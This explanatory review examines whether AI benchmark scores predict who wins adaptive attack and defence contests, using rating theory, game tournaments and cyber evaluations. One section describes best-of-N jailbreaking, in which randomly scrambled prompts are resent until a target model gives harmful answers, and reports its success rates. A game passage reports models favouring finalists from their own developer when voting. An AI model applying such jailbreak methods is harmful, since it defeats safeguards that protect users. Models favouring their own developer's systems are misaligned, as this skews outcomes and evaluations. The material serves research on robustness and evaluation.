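# Do benchmark capability scores predict who wins when attackers and defenders adapt?

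## Capability scores, adaptive contests and what counts as prediction

A capability score is an AI system's result on a fixed set of tasks, or an index that combines several such results. Developers publish these scores with every new model, and buyers, journalists and governments use them to rank systems. Many people also use the scores to predict how a system would perform against an opponent, for example as an attacker of computer networks or as a chatbot that strangers try to trick into breaking its rules. An opponent, unlike a fixed test, can study what the system does and change its own method in response. A contest in which at least one side does this is an adaptive contest, and it is two-sided if both do. Researchers have used mathematics, games, controlled experiments, public competitions and records of real intrusions to study how well scores predict the outcomes of such contests.

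The company Anthropic announced the language model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles, in which the solver must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. It is unclear how well this score predicts the model's chances against a company's network while a security team watches the logs. Even AISI's larger simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

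### What goes into a capability score

The simplest score is the percentage of questions answered correctly. MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, is a harder successor to the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) describes how trivial and noisy questions were removed and the number of answer options was raised from four to ten, so that blind guessing scores about 10% instead of 25%. Scores varied by about 2% across 24 prompt styles, compared with 4–5% on MMLU. The test set has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, according to *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026).

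*Cybench* (2024), which comes closer to the network case, collected 40 professional-level capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks from human competitions and measured each task's difficulty by the fastest human team's time. The hardest had taken 24 hours and 54 minutes. Without hints, none of the eight models in the 2024 trials could solve a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. A language model cannot run commands by itself, so the testers put each one inside a harness, the software that gives a model prompts, tools and memory. They tried four harnesses, and any Cybench score reflects both the model and the harness.

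A solve rate also doesn't show how the system reached its result. *BSides 2026* (Underhill, 2026), a trade-press article, reports on a conference talk by the researcher Tarun Koyalwar, who tested models on 54 web applications and examined every step they took. In many failed runs, the model identified the right vulnerability but then sent a malformed request or attacked the wrong host. In some runs scored as successes, it used credentials that the test environment had exposed by accident. Scores may therefore understate what a model could do with a better harness, or may partly reflect flaws in the test.

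An index pools many tests. The research group Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses the approach of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models and benchmarks on one numerical scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, or how fast the score climbs around the point where C equals D. At that point the model should score 50%. Epoch AI fits C, D and α together to the observed results, then rescales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2024) has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, 2025) has 150. Two benchmarks of equal difficulty can have different slopes, so the same gain in capability can raise their scores by very different amounts. When a model's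 capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on the WeirdML benchmark and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

The formula compares the model's capability, C, with the benchmark's difficulty, D, which stays fixed however the model behaves. In a contest, an opponent takes the benchmark's place (player ratings use a similar curve) and can become harder to beat. A single C has limits even among fixed tests. Most people score near-perfectly on ARC-AGI and close to chance on difficult science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* observes that one index cannot reproduce both patterns.

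### Attackers, targets and success rates

The target is the model or system under attack. Testers who red-team language models look for prompts that make the target break its rules. In computer security, the target is a machine, a service or a network. Both fields usually measure the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempted attacks, tasks or battles in which the attacker reaches its goal. ASR@k allows the attacker k attempts and counts a success if any of them works.

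The choice of k, the number of attempts allowed, can matter more than the choice of model. The same single-attempt attack success rate (ASR) of 5% can lead to very different results over repeated attempts. If every attempt has an independent 5% chance, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, in ten attempts and about 99% in a hundred. If instead the attack always works on one target in twenty and never on the rest, a hundred attempts still succeed on only 5% of targets.

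When attacker and target are both language models, researchers often relate ASR to the capability gap, which is the attacker's capability score minus the target's. They commonly convert each score of s percent to log-odds, ln(s/(100 − s)), before subtracting, because points are harder to gain near the ceiling. An attacker at 80% facing a target at 60% has a gap of 0.98, while the same 20-point difference between 99% and 79% gives a gap of 3.27.

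Tests of attack and defence differ in how far the other side can react. In a static test, the tasks, attacks or opponent stay the same whatever the tested system does. MMLU-Pro is static, and so is a fixed list of known trick prompts. A jeopardy CTF, the format of Cybench's tasks, consists of separate puzzles with no opponent interfering. In an attack/defence CTF, each team defends its own services while attacking those of the others. Organisers have to check availability, meaning that defended services still work for ordinary users, because a team could otherwise block every attack by switching its services off. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising or testing attacks and defences. Some ranges have a live defender, a person or agent that monitors and changes the network during the attack, but others, like AISI's, do not. Of these formats, only the attack/defence CTF and the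 range with a live defender are adaptive contests.

### Three meanings of "predict"

A score can predict who wins in three senses. The first is ranking, which means that contestants with higher scores win more often. The second is calibration, which means that some formula converts the score into the right probability of winning. The third is transfer, which means that the ranking and the probabilities still hold against opponents that were not in the data.

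A score can rank competitors correctly but give poorly calibrated probabilities of winning. If a formula gives A a 90% chance of beating B and A wins 55 of 100 matches, the ranking was right but the probability was far too high. Someone choosing between two security products may need only the ranking, but a hospital that wants to know whether its network would survive a given attacker needs the probability. Even a formula that was well calibrated on past matches may not transfer to new opponents. A defender who has read the attacker's logs since the formula was fitted is in effect a new opponent, even with the same staff and software.

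Psychometrics, the science of mental testing, judges a test of ability by its predictive validity, which is how well it predicts performance on other, related tasks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) applies this standard to language models. An adaptive contest is an awkward task to predict because its difficulty depends on what the opponent chooses to do.

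### Rank correlation and range restriction

Studies of ranking usually report a rank correlation. The common version, Spearman's, replaces each value by its position in the order and measures how well the two orders agree, from 1 (identical) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reversed). Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of contestants and d the difference between a contestant's two ranks. Take eight invented models, each with a benchmark score and a share of contests won against the same outside opponents:

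| Model | Score | Contests won | Rank by score | Rank by wins | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 | 61% | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 87 | 70% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 86 | 58% | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 85 | 66% | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 70 | 45% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| F | 55 | 38% | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| G | 40 | 20% | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| H | 25 | 11% | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 10. The correlation over all eight models is 1 − 60/504, or 0.88, which makes the score look like an excellent guide. For the same contests, the correlation over the top four models alone is 1 − 60/60, or zero. A to D lie within three points of each other, and the other things that decide a match (the harness, a particular trick, luck) easily outweigh three points.

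This weakening of a correlation among systems with similar scores is called range restriction. A researcher who compares only the newest models may find that scores hardly matter, while another who includes small, old models may find that scores matter enormously, and both can be right about the same contest. The first result is relevant to a buyer choosing among the leading models, and the second to a defender wondering whether a much stronger attacker will get through.

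### How well fixed tests predict one another

Benchmark scores predict other benchmark scores rather well. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, first posted in June 2026, Zeng and Papailiopoulos gathered public results into a table of 84 models by 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells filled. They hid half of each model's known scores and estimated them from the rest of the table. Their method converts percentages to log-odds, puts every benchmark on a common scale, and treats each score as the sum of a level for the model, a level for the benchmark and a correction built from two hidden factors. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 for guessing each benchmark's average.

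Two factors in a separate analysis of the completed table may explain why so little information is enough for prediction. The first tracks general capability. The strongest models score highest on it, and all 133 benchmarks load on it in the same direction. The second separates domains, with coding and long documents towards one end and competition mathematics and web research towards the other.

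Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that accuracy varied by benchmark, with a median error under 15% of the true score on 35 of the 49 they checked. The estimates put 92.1% of pairs in the right order when the true scores were at least five points apart, and 83.8% when closer pairs were included. Newly released models were harder to predict. For 27 of them, estimated using only older models as training data, the median error was 9.2 points when one of the new model's scores was known and 4.8 points when five were known.

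Krumdick and colleagues reached a similar result using a different method. They ran 65 models themselves in one consistent framework, and could then predict a new model's results on 112 held-out tasks, with a mean error under 7%, from its answers to just 16 well-chosen questions. Their main analysis leaves out models built for extended reasoning, which limits how far the result applies to current systems, though a preliminary check suggested that the method works for those models too.

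Some of the agreement in public scores is probably spurious. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that developers' own figures may be optimistic, which can inflate correlations, and that changing the harness alone can shift a score by five points or more. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a test of office work and a test of web search, but it was based on only five frontier models. Two unrelated benchmarks will rank five models in the same order by chance once in 120 times, so anyone who searches more than a hundred benchmarks for the best match should expect to find an identical ranking. Small samples can therefore make a score look more predictive than it is, while range restriction can hide its value.

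Of the 132 benchmarks with enough shared data for pairwise comparison, a safety suite was the hardest to predict from the others. Its highest correlation with another benchmark was only 0.62, compared with 0.97 for the median benchmark. This result from a single suite is at most a hint that resistance to misuse may not simply follow from general ability. All this predictive accuracy was also measured on tests that nobody alters in response to the model taking them.

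### Saturated tests and the demand for forecasts

By 2026 hacking benchmarks had a more basic problem, because the best models could solve nearly all the tasks. *Section 3*, an online digest of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, lists first-attempt results on 35 of Cybench's 40 tasks: 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 100% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. A benchmark is saturated when scores reach its ceiling. Saturation is the extreme case of range restriction, since equal scores cannot rank the models. Yet Anthropic (2026) reported a large improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview on many other tests, and Mythos Preview also got further through AISI's simulated corporate network.

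Benchmark saturation also muddled comparisons between companies. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared to match Mythos Preview partly because scores on many of the benchmarks in use were close to the maximum, although the released version of Mythos Preview was much better at developing working exploits. Both models also saturated AISI's suite of cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

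Governments and companies wanted to measure what a model could do once released. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reported that US federal agencies had until August 1, 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models. It also reported that Anthropic was working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a benchmark that would measure the harm that follows from a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) rather than whether one is possible. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his firm's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks and that the field was still very far from measuring danger in a real environment. Armadin sells continuous red-teaming and has a commercial interest in that verdict, but AISI had reached a similar view of its own tests. It expected environments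 without defences to soon stop distinguishing between the strongest models, and planned new ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response.

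## Theory: when one number per contestant can forecast a match

A rating is a number per contestant, fitted to the results of past matches, and the difference between two ratings gives the forecast for the next match. The standard formula is the Bradley–Terry model, written here on the scale that Arpad Elo introduced for chess:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) gives such ratings for 39 language models that played chess against one another. Gemini 4 Carbon is rated 1,648, GPT-6 Astra 1,437 and GPT-5.5 1,245. Carbon leads Astra by 211 points, so its expected score against Astra is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.53)), or about 77%. This is not exactly its probability of winning, because a draw usually counts as half a win. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses the same convention for ratings based on 1.8 million comparisons of chatbot answers.

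Elo's own procedure adds K × (result − expected result) to each contestant's rating after every game, with K set at 16 or 32. At K = 32, Carbon would gain about 7 points for beating Astra and drop about 25 for losing.

The formula puts all skill on one dimension, so its predictions are always transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. It also requires the odds to multiply, which is a stricter condition. Carbon's odds against Astra are about 3.4 to 1 and Astra's against GPT-5.5 are about 3 to 1, so Carbon's odds against GPT-5.5 must be about 10 to 1, or 91%. If Carbon won only 80% of those games, the results would still be transitive, but no three ratings could reproduce them. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) calls the stricter condition additivity and argues that real games are transitive without being additive.

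### Cycles that a rating cannot record

Rock, paper and scissors each beat one opponent and lose to the other. Ratings fitted to a full round of matches must reproduce each contestant's total wins, and these totals are equal, so all three get the same rating. The formula then gives 50% for every match, although the rules determine every winner. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, use this case to show that ratings can have no predictive power even in a perfectly predictable game.

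They also point out that a rating depends on who else is in the pool. If a second copy of scissors joins the game above, rock wins two of its three matches, each pair of scissors wins one and draws one, and paper wins one. Rock then ranks first and paper last, even though paper still beats rock every time. An attacking system could likewise top a ranking because the organisers happened to include several similar defenders that it can beat.

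Most games lie somewhere between chess-like order and rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues separate the two elements by converting every win probability to log-odds. Each contestant's average log-odds against the whole field (counting zero against itself) is its rating, and differences between ratings make up the transitive part of the results. Whatever remains is the cyclic part. Here is the calculation for three invented contestants:

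| Match | True chance that the first wins | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part | Chance from ratings alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A v. B | 80% | 1.39 | 0.33 | 1.06 | 58% |
| B v. C | 80% | 1.39 | 0.33 | 1.06 | 58% |
| A v. C | 40% | −0.41 | 0.65 | −1.06 | 66% |

The ratings correctly put A ahead of B and B ahead of C, but they also make A the favourite against C, even though C beats A 60% of the time. Ratings can reproduce the results exactly only if the log-odds around the loop (A against B, B against C, C against A) add up to zero. Here they add up to 3.18, and the cyclic part of each match's log-odds is a third of that total.

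With more contestants, Balduzzi and colleagues approximate the cyclic part by giving each contestant two or more extra numbers that describe its style. These can raise its predicted chance of beating one opponent and lower its chance against another. For three Go programs that formed a cycle, ordinary ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings, while the extended ratings gave the right one in all three.

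Even so, the simple rating is hard to beat in practice. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight sets of real results, including chess, Go, tennis and votes on chatbot answers. For most of the sets, they estimated ratings on one half of the data and added them to a model fitted on the other half. If Bradley–Terry were right, the added ratings should not have helped. The tests rejected Bradley–Terry on all eight sets. Yet in six of the eight, Elo or a close relative forecast the next result better than the more flexible methods did. In tennis, Elo's average error (logarithmic loss, where always forecasting 50% scores 0.693) was 0.624, compared with 0.682 for a method that used each pair's own past win rate.

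Tang and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of data. Most pairs of players have met rarely or never, and a method with many parameters needs many matches to estimate them. In the card game Hearthstone, where 27 contestants had played an average of over 4,600 games each, the extended ratings did forecast slightly better. A new attacker and a new defender have no shared history, so a single number for each may be the best forecast available even where its assumptions are false. This is only a weak reason to use Elo, because Tang and colleagues also show that it can fail to give a consistent order when the choice of who plays whom is lopsided, even if the underlying results are transitive.

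### Where cycles should be most common

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that cycles are concentrated among players of middling strength. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top. Height represents transitive strength, and the width at each height represents the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles. The few strategies near the bottom lose to everything, and the few near the top come close to perfect play. In the middle, many different styles perform about equally well on average, but each does badly against some opponents.

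The argument includes a proof that long cycles exist. In a game with many moves, two players can use their early moves to signal which strategy each is following while each can still win or lose. They can then play out any result assigned to that pairing in advance, so the results across pairings can form a cycle. Noughts and crosses allows any pattern of results among 47 strategies, and Go allows a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues concede that people would hardly ever play such strategies and that the proof doesn't establish the spinning-top shape. They rely on measurements in nine games for that.

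Later work supports the claim, with some exceptions. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in chess results under two measures of strength. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) identified three games, including a league of StarCraft II agents, in which the number of cycles correlated strongly with strength, unlike in Hex and similar games.

If hacking and jailbreaking have this spinning-top shape, ratings should be most reliable near perfect play. The best model on a leaderboard may be far from that point. How far depends on how much room for improvement the contest leaves, which nobody knows for network attacks. The nine games were also symmetric, or were made symmetric by having each pair play twice with the sides swapped, but a hospital and its attacker don't swap sides.

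### Separate scores for attack and defence

A one-way contest needs two numbers per system, an attack score a and a defence score d. In the simplest version, the log-odds that system i breaks system j are a_i − d_j. This formula is Epoch AI's curve with a defence score in place of a benchmark's difficulty.

Take two invented systems. X has an attack score of 2 and a defence score of 0, and Y has the reverse. Both average 1, so a single averaged score would forecast 50% whoever attacked whom. The two-role model gives these chances of a successful attack:

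| Attacker | Target: X | Target: Y |
|---|---|---|
| X | 88% | 50% |
| Y | 50% | 12% |

The average is still useful when X and Y attack each other at the same time, as in an attack/defence CTF. X's log-odds of breaking in minus Y's equals (a_X + d_X) − (a_Y + d_Y). The contestant with the higher total is therefore the favourite, but the totals barely constrain the chance of any particular break-in. A good record in two-way contests could come from strong attack, strong defence or a mixture.

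How much this matters depends on the correlation between the two abilities. If a benchmark measures attack perfectly and the Pearson correlation between attack and defence is 0.3, the benchmark accounts for 0.3², or 9%, of the variation in defence. A buyer who used it to choose the system that is hardest to break would do little better than choosing at random. With a correlation of 0.9, the benchmark would account for 81% of the variation, and one score would be enough for most purposes.

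*The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) tested 18 language models in two opposed roles. In each round, one model wrote a programming puzzle that it had to be able to solve itself, and another tried to solve it. Win rates in the two roles had a rank correlation of 0.81. But Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 86% of valid puzzles and won 34% of its rounds as the puzzle-setter, while GPT-5.5 on a low reasoning setting solved 89% and won under 10%. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 70% and won 2%. The models' solve rates also ranged from 21% for GPT-4o to 99% for GPT-5.4, and a range that wide makes for a high correlation. Setting a puzzle is only loosely like attacking a system, and solving one is even less like defending it, so the correlation between attack and defense in security could be quite different.

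Games with more roles need more scores. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) estimated each model's skill separately in each of four roles in the bluffing game Werewolf, because raw win rates mixed skill with luck in role assignment.

### Repeated attempts and many openings

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts, and the chance passes 50% at the 69th. When p is small, the overall chance of success depends almost entirely on the product of p and k. If a defender halves p to 0.5%, the attacker can get back to 14% by making 30 attempts instead of 15. A larger attack budget can therefore cancel out a real improvement in the target, and no capability score includes that budget.

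The same arithmetic applies to openings, because an attacker needs only one and the defender has to close them all. If each of fifteen services has a 1% chance of being breached, the attacker has a 14% chance of getting in. With two hundred such services, the chance is 87%. An average defence score is misleading when the services differ in strength. If fourteen services each have a 0.1% chance of being breached and one has a 20% chance, the attacker's chance of getting in is 21%. Making the fourteen strong services impenetrable would reduce it only to 20%, whereas making the weak one as strong as the others would reduce it to 1.5%.

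*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models a defender who spreads effort over many openings. The effect of adding openings depends on whether signs of an attack on one help the defender detect attacks on the others. If they don't help at all, defence at each opening can become ineffective as the number of openings grows. If the information carries over fully, the number of openings no longer affects the balance between the two sides' investments. Bono derives both results from assumed equations and does not fit them to intrusion data.

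### How attack success grows with attempts

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured how the attack success rate (ASR) grows over many more attempts. Their attack scrambles some letters and randomly changes capitals in a harmful request, sending new versions until the target gives a harmful answer. Across 159 requests, the ASR against Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000.

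No single p for all requests fits these two figures. To reach 41% in 100 tries, p would have to be about 0.5%. At that rate, practically every request would succeed well before the 10,000th try, but 22% still had not succeeded by that point. Hughes and colleagues found that −ln(ASR) roughly followed a power law in the number of tries N, −ln(ASR) = a × N^(−b), where a and b vary by model. A curve of this form through the two points has a b of about 0.28 and gives an ASR of roughly 62% at 1,000 tries. For text attacks, curves fitted to the first 1,000 tries forecast the ASR at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, but the forecasts were too low for the targets that were easiest to break.

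Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the slow growth in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* using the same jailbreaking data. They found that the chance of breaking each request within k tries did follow 1 − (1 − p)^k, but that p differed between requests. The easy requests are broken early, so the later tries go to requests with a very small p. If p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the average share of requests still unbroken after k tries would be 1/(k + 1), which is 1% after 99 tries. If p were 50% for every request, the share would drop below 1% after seven tries.

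Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law appears only if very small values of p are common enough in a specific mathematical sense. Llama 3 8B had no such group of requests with very small p. The attack broke it on every request within the budget, and its ASR rose faster than any power law. The useful measurement is therefore the distribution of p across requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this with a Beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), estimates it from a small number of tries per request, and uses it to calculate the ASR for larger numbers of tries.

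The exact form of the curve is in dispute. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the exponent b drifts as tries accumulate, because p is closer to log-normally distributed, with fewer requests very near zero than a power law needs. Biroli's five-number model, fitted to at most 100 variations of each request, predicted results at 10,000 variations. The tests covered open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems.

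### Learning between attempts

All these curves describe an attacker who draws each variation at random, ignoring previous answers, and a target that never changes. Biroli notes that the model does not cover iterative attacks, which build each new prompt on the result of the last. If the attacker learns between tries, each try i has its own success probability pᵢ, and the chance of at least one success in k tries becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_k).

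In the earlier example, an attacker with a 1% chance of success per try had a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 tries. If the attacker learns enough to add one percentage point per try, the last try has a 15% chance of success and the overall chance rises to 72%. If the defender learns instead, and each failed try halves the chance of the next, the overall chance stays just under 2% however long the attacker continues. The first try has a 1% chance in every case, so measuring it more precisely can't show which case applies.

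Detection also lowers the attacker's chance of success. Suppose each failed try carries a 10% risk that the defender notices and permanently shuts the attacker out. An attacker with p = 1% and unlimited tries then succeeds only about 9% of the time, whereas the original formula gives a probability approaching 100%. AISI's simulated networks do not include this risk.

In Henniger and Poesia's duels, both models could see the results of earlier rounds, and there is some direct evidence that they learned from them. Across 918 duels, opponents solved 594 of the puzzles set in the first round and 490 of those set in the fourteenth. Three outside models that attempted all the puzzles also did worse on the later ones, so the puzzles had become harder. The strongest model's score fell by 0.33 percentage points per round and the weakest's by 0.81.

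### When both sides improve

The rating formula depends only on the gap between the two ratings. An attacker at 1,500 points has a 64% chance against a defender at 1,400, the same as at 1,700 against 1,600. Both sides can improve on a fixed test without changing the gap in ability. Suppose an attacker goes from 50% to 88% on some benchmark while its target goes from 27% to 73%. Each has gained 2 in log-odds, so the gap between them is still 1. If that gap determines the contest, the attack has a 73% chance of success both before and after. But the gap in percentage points has shrunk from 23 to 15, which could be mistaken for a gain by the defender.

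Equal gains cancel only if a unit of improvement is worth the same to both sides. In Bono's model, the odds of a breach are the original odds multiplied by a factor for the attacker's AI and divided by a factor for the defender's. If the probability of a breach was 20% and both factors rise to 3, the probability stays at 20%. But Bono also lets the attacker's AI weaken the defence, for example by finding ways around the detection software in use, and a defender that has invested more has more to lose this way. If the attacker's AI halves the defender's gain, so that the defender's factor is 2 instead of 3, the probability rises to 27%.

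Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked in 2019 what happens when attacker and defender both increase their investment. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), they found that the answer varied widely between military technologies, and that missiles were among those likely to favour the attacker. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that any such calculation assumes companies invest in defence. If only attackers improve, the gap widens. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that a single balance can be defined, since the term may refer to the damage done, the difficulty of an attack or the temptation to launch one. A forecast therefore has to specify what counts as winning.

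### What a score needs in order to forecast a contest

Scores are enough to identify the favourite if the first three conditions below hold. Estimating the probability of winning also requires the fourth and fifth, and forecasting results against unfamiliar opponents requires the sixth.

1. The score measures the ability that the role calls for, or one closely correlated with it. In a one-way attack this means attack on one side and defence on the other.
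2. The contestants being compared don't beat one another in cycles.
3. They compete on equal terms, with similar harnesses, numbers of attempts and openings to attack or defend.
4. Someone has fitted the curve from score gap to probability on real contests, and the log-odds roughly add up along chains of opponents.
5. The number of attempts and openings is known, as is the spread of success rates across them, and those rates stay constant during the contest or change in a way that past contests have revealed.
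6. The new opponent resembles those in the data, including in how fast it learns.

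## Games: ratings, direct matches and opponents trained to exploit

Games should be the easiest contests to predict from a single score per contestant. A chess rating comes from playing chess, so it measures the ability needed in the next match, while a benchmark of puzzles or exam questions can only measure something related. The rules of a game also determine who won, and programs can play as many matches as the budget allows.

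Playing many matches matters because luck can hide skill. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had each pair of language models play 20,000 hands of two-player poker. The models played every series of 100 hands twice, swapping seats and cards in between, which removed much of the luck of the deal. They could also adapt to each other, because within a series each model saw the full record of earlier hands, including the cards its opponent had held.

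### How orderly the results are within one game

The most orderly results come from Werewolf, in which two secret werewolves try to outlast six villagers. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues collected 31,472 games among eight models and counted, for each pair, how often one did better than the other in the same game. They found no cycles, in which model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Elo ratings, a count of opponents beaten and a voting method that gives priority to the most lopsided pairings all put the eight models in the same order. The official overall rating, which combines each model's results in the four roles, also gave that order.

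They then repeated the analysis on random samples of the games. Samples as large as the full set contained 0.05 cycles on average, but samples of 1,000 games contained about two. A small tournament can therefore produce cycles by chance, and most contests between AI attackers and defenders have far fewer than 1,000 matches. The Werewolf comparison also averages over roles and teammates, so it could miss cycles that arise only when particular models meet in particular roles.

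The poker results were less consistent. GPT-5.2 had a winning record against all nine opponents, taking between 57% and 76% of its matches. GPT-5 mini lost the most chips of the ten models, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash, which both finished above it. Their playing styles may explain this. Constant raising is generally a poor strategy, but it works well against a player who folds too much. GPT-5 mini opened with a raise on 98% of its hands when it acted first, and Gemini 3 Pro folded to such raises 44% of the time, more often than any other model.

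The ranking also depends on what counts as winning. Grok 4 had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents but came third by chips won, because it won heavily in the matches that suited it.

In games with more than two players, a model's results can also depend on who else is playing. In each of the 999 games in *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026), seven models negotiated and voted one another out, and the eliminated players then chose the winner. Murphy rated the models on the assumption that a model's skill stays the same whoever the other players are. But voters from a finalist's own developer were 8.3 percentage points more likely to back that finalist than other voters were, even though the players had anonymised names. For OpenAI finalists, the difference was 15.7 points. Murphy acknowledges that this calls the rating model into question. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, where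 chance would give about 22, so favouritism is unlikely to explain its whole lead, but it could easily change the order of models with similar ratings.

### How far a model's place changes between games

A model's rating in one game is a poor predictor of its rating in some other games. Ten models played both chess and poker in the tests by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, and the rank correlation between the published rankings works out at only 0.16. Gemini 3 Pro was first in chess and eighth in poker. The chess and Werewolf rankings are more alike, with a correlation of 0.62 over eight models. Small changes to a game affect the rankings much less. When the chess matches started from 20 different openings, only the top two models changed places.

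*Schedule, Rank, Profile* extends the comparison to 39 models and ten games, with 147,015 matches. Its overall rating gives every game equal weight. Gemini 4 Carbon leads, with first place in six of the nine games it played and second in two. But it finished last of 39 in Dots and Boxes, where players draw lines between dots to close off squares, even though it generated more than twice as much text per turn as any other model.

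Two models with the same overall rating can also be badly matched in a particular game. In an earlier release of the ratings, Claude Opus 5 had 247 points and GPT-5.6 Sol had 243, which implies an almost even contest. Their places in each game and their direct matches were as follows:

| Game | Opus 5's place | Sol's place | Opus 5 wins | Draws | Sol wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 6 | 27 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
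| Four in a Row | 6 | 23 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Dots and Boxes | 7 | 18 | 28 | 0 | 8 |
| Lines of Action | 6 | 11 | 14 | 1 | 3 |
| Dark Hex | 9 | 8 | 25 | 0 | 15 |
| Coin Game | 14 | 12 | 7 | 26 | 7 |
| Chess | 26 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Poker | 6 | 2 | 82 | 0 | 118 |
| Bargaining | 30 | 12 | 2 | 12 | 8 |

The model ranked higher in a game won more of the direct matches in seven of the nine games. In the other two, Dark Hex and Coin Game, the models' ratings were within 11 points of each other. The ratings were fitted to data that included these matches, so this is not a true test of prediction, but the direct matches are a small part of each model's record. The overall rating would have been nearly useless for predicting these results, because Opus 5 won 54 of 68 matches across the first four board games in the table but lost all eight at chess.

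Averaging over games also hides how one-sided individual contests are. Within a single game, the typical gap between a model and an opponent is 235 points, which gives the stronger one an expected score of about 79%. On the overall scale, the typical gap is 92 points, which gives an expected score of about 63%. A security benchmark that averages over many kinds of task could similarly make contests look closer than they are.

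General ability still matters somewhat. The newest flagship models hold the top places, and small or older models hold the bottom ones. But in the middle of the table, each model from 14th to 24th place is within 9 points of its neighbours, and many of their margins of error overlap, which is another case of range restriction. The comparison is also between contests, so it can't show directly how well an ordinary benchmark would predict the results of any of these games.

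The harness, the software around the model, also had a large effect. Eight models re-entered the ratings with updated harnesses, and all eight gained between 21 and 101 points. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, enough to turn an even match into one with an expected score of 64%. None of the 15 unchanged entries moved by more than 27 points. A rating therefore measures a model together with its harness, and a forecast can fail just because one side has improved its harness.

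### Measuring strength against a single opponent

A cheaper way to rate a player is to test it against one standard opponent. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, does this for chess models, using a version of the engine Stockfish limited to a nominal strength of 2000. If a model scores a share S of the available points against the engine, its rating is

2000 + 400 × log₁₀(S/(1 − S))

The strongest CHSM8 model is rated 1890, equivalent to scoring about 35% against the engine. Two rival models are rated 2001 and 2021 by the same measure. The Elo formula gives the CHSM8 model an expected score of 35% against the first rival and 32% against the second. In direct matches it scored 57.5% and 56.1%, beating both higher-rated models.

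Chance is unlikely to explain the mismatch between the ratings and the direct results. Badanin puts a rating's margin of error at about 50 points after 200 games and 30 after 1,000. The rating gaps between the models would have to shift by roughly 165 and 175 points to match the direct results. The results with the higher-rated rival form a cycle, in which the engine beats the CHSM8 model, the model beats the rival, and the rival narrowly beats the engine, though that last result is well within the margin of error.

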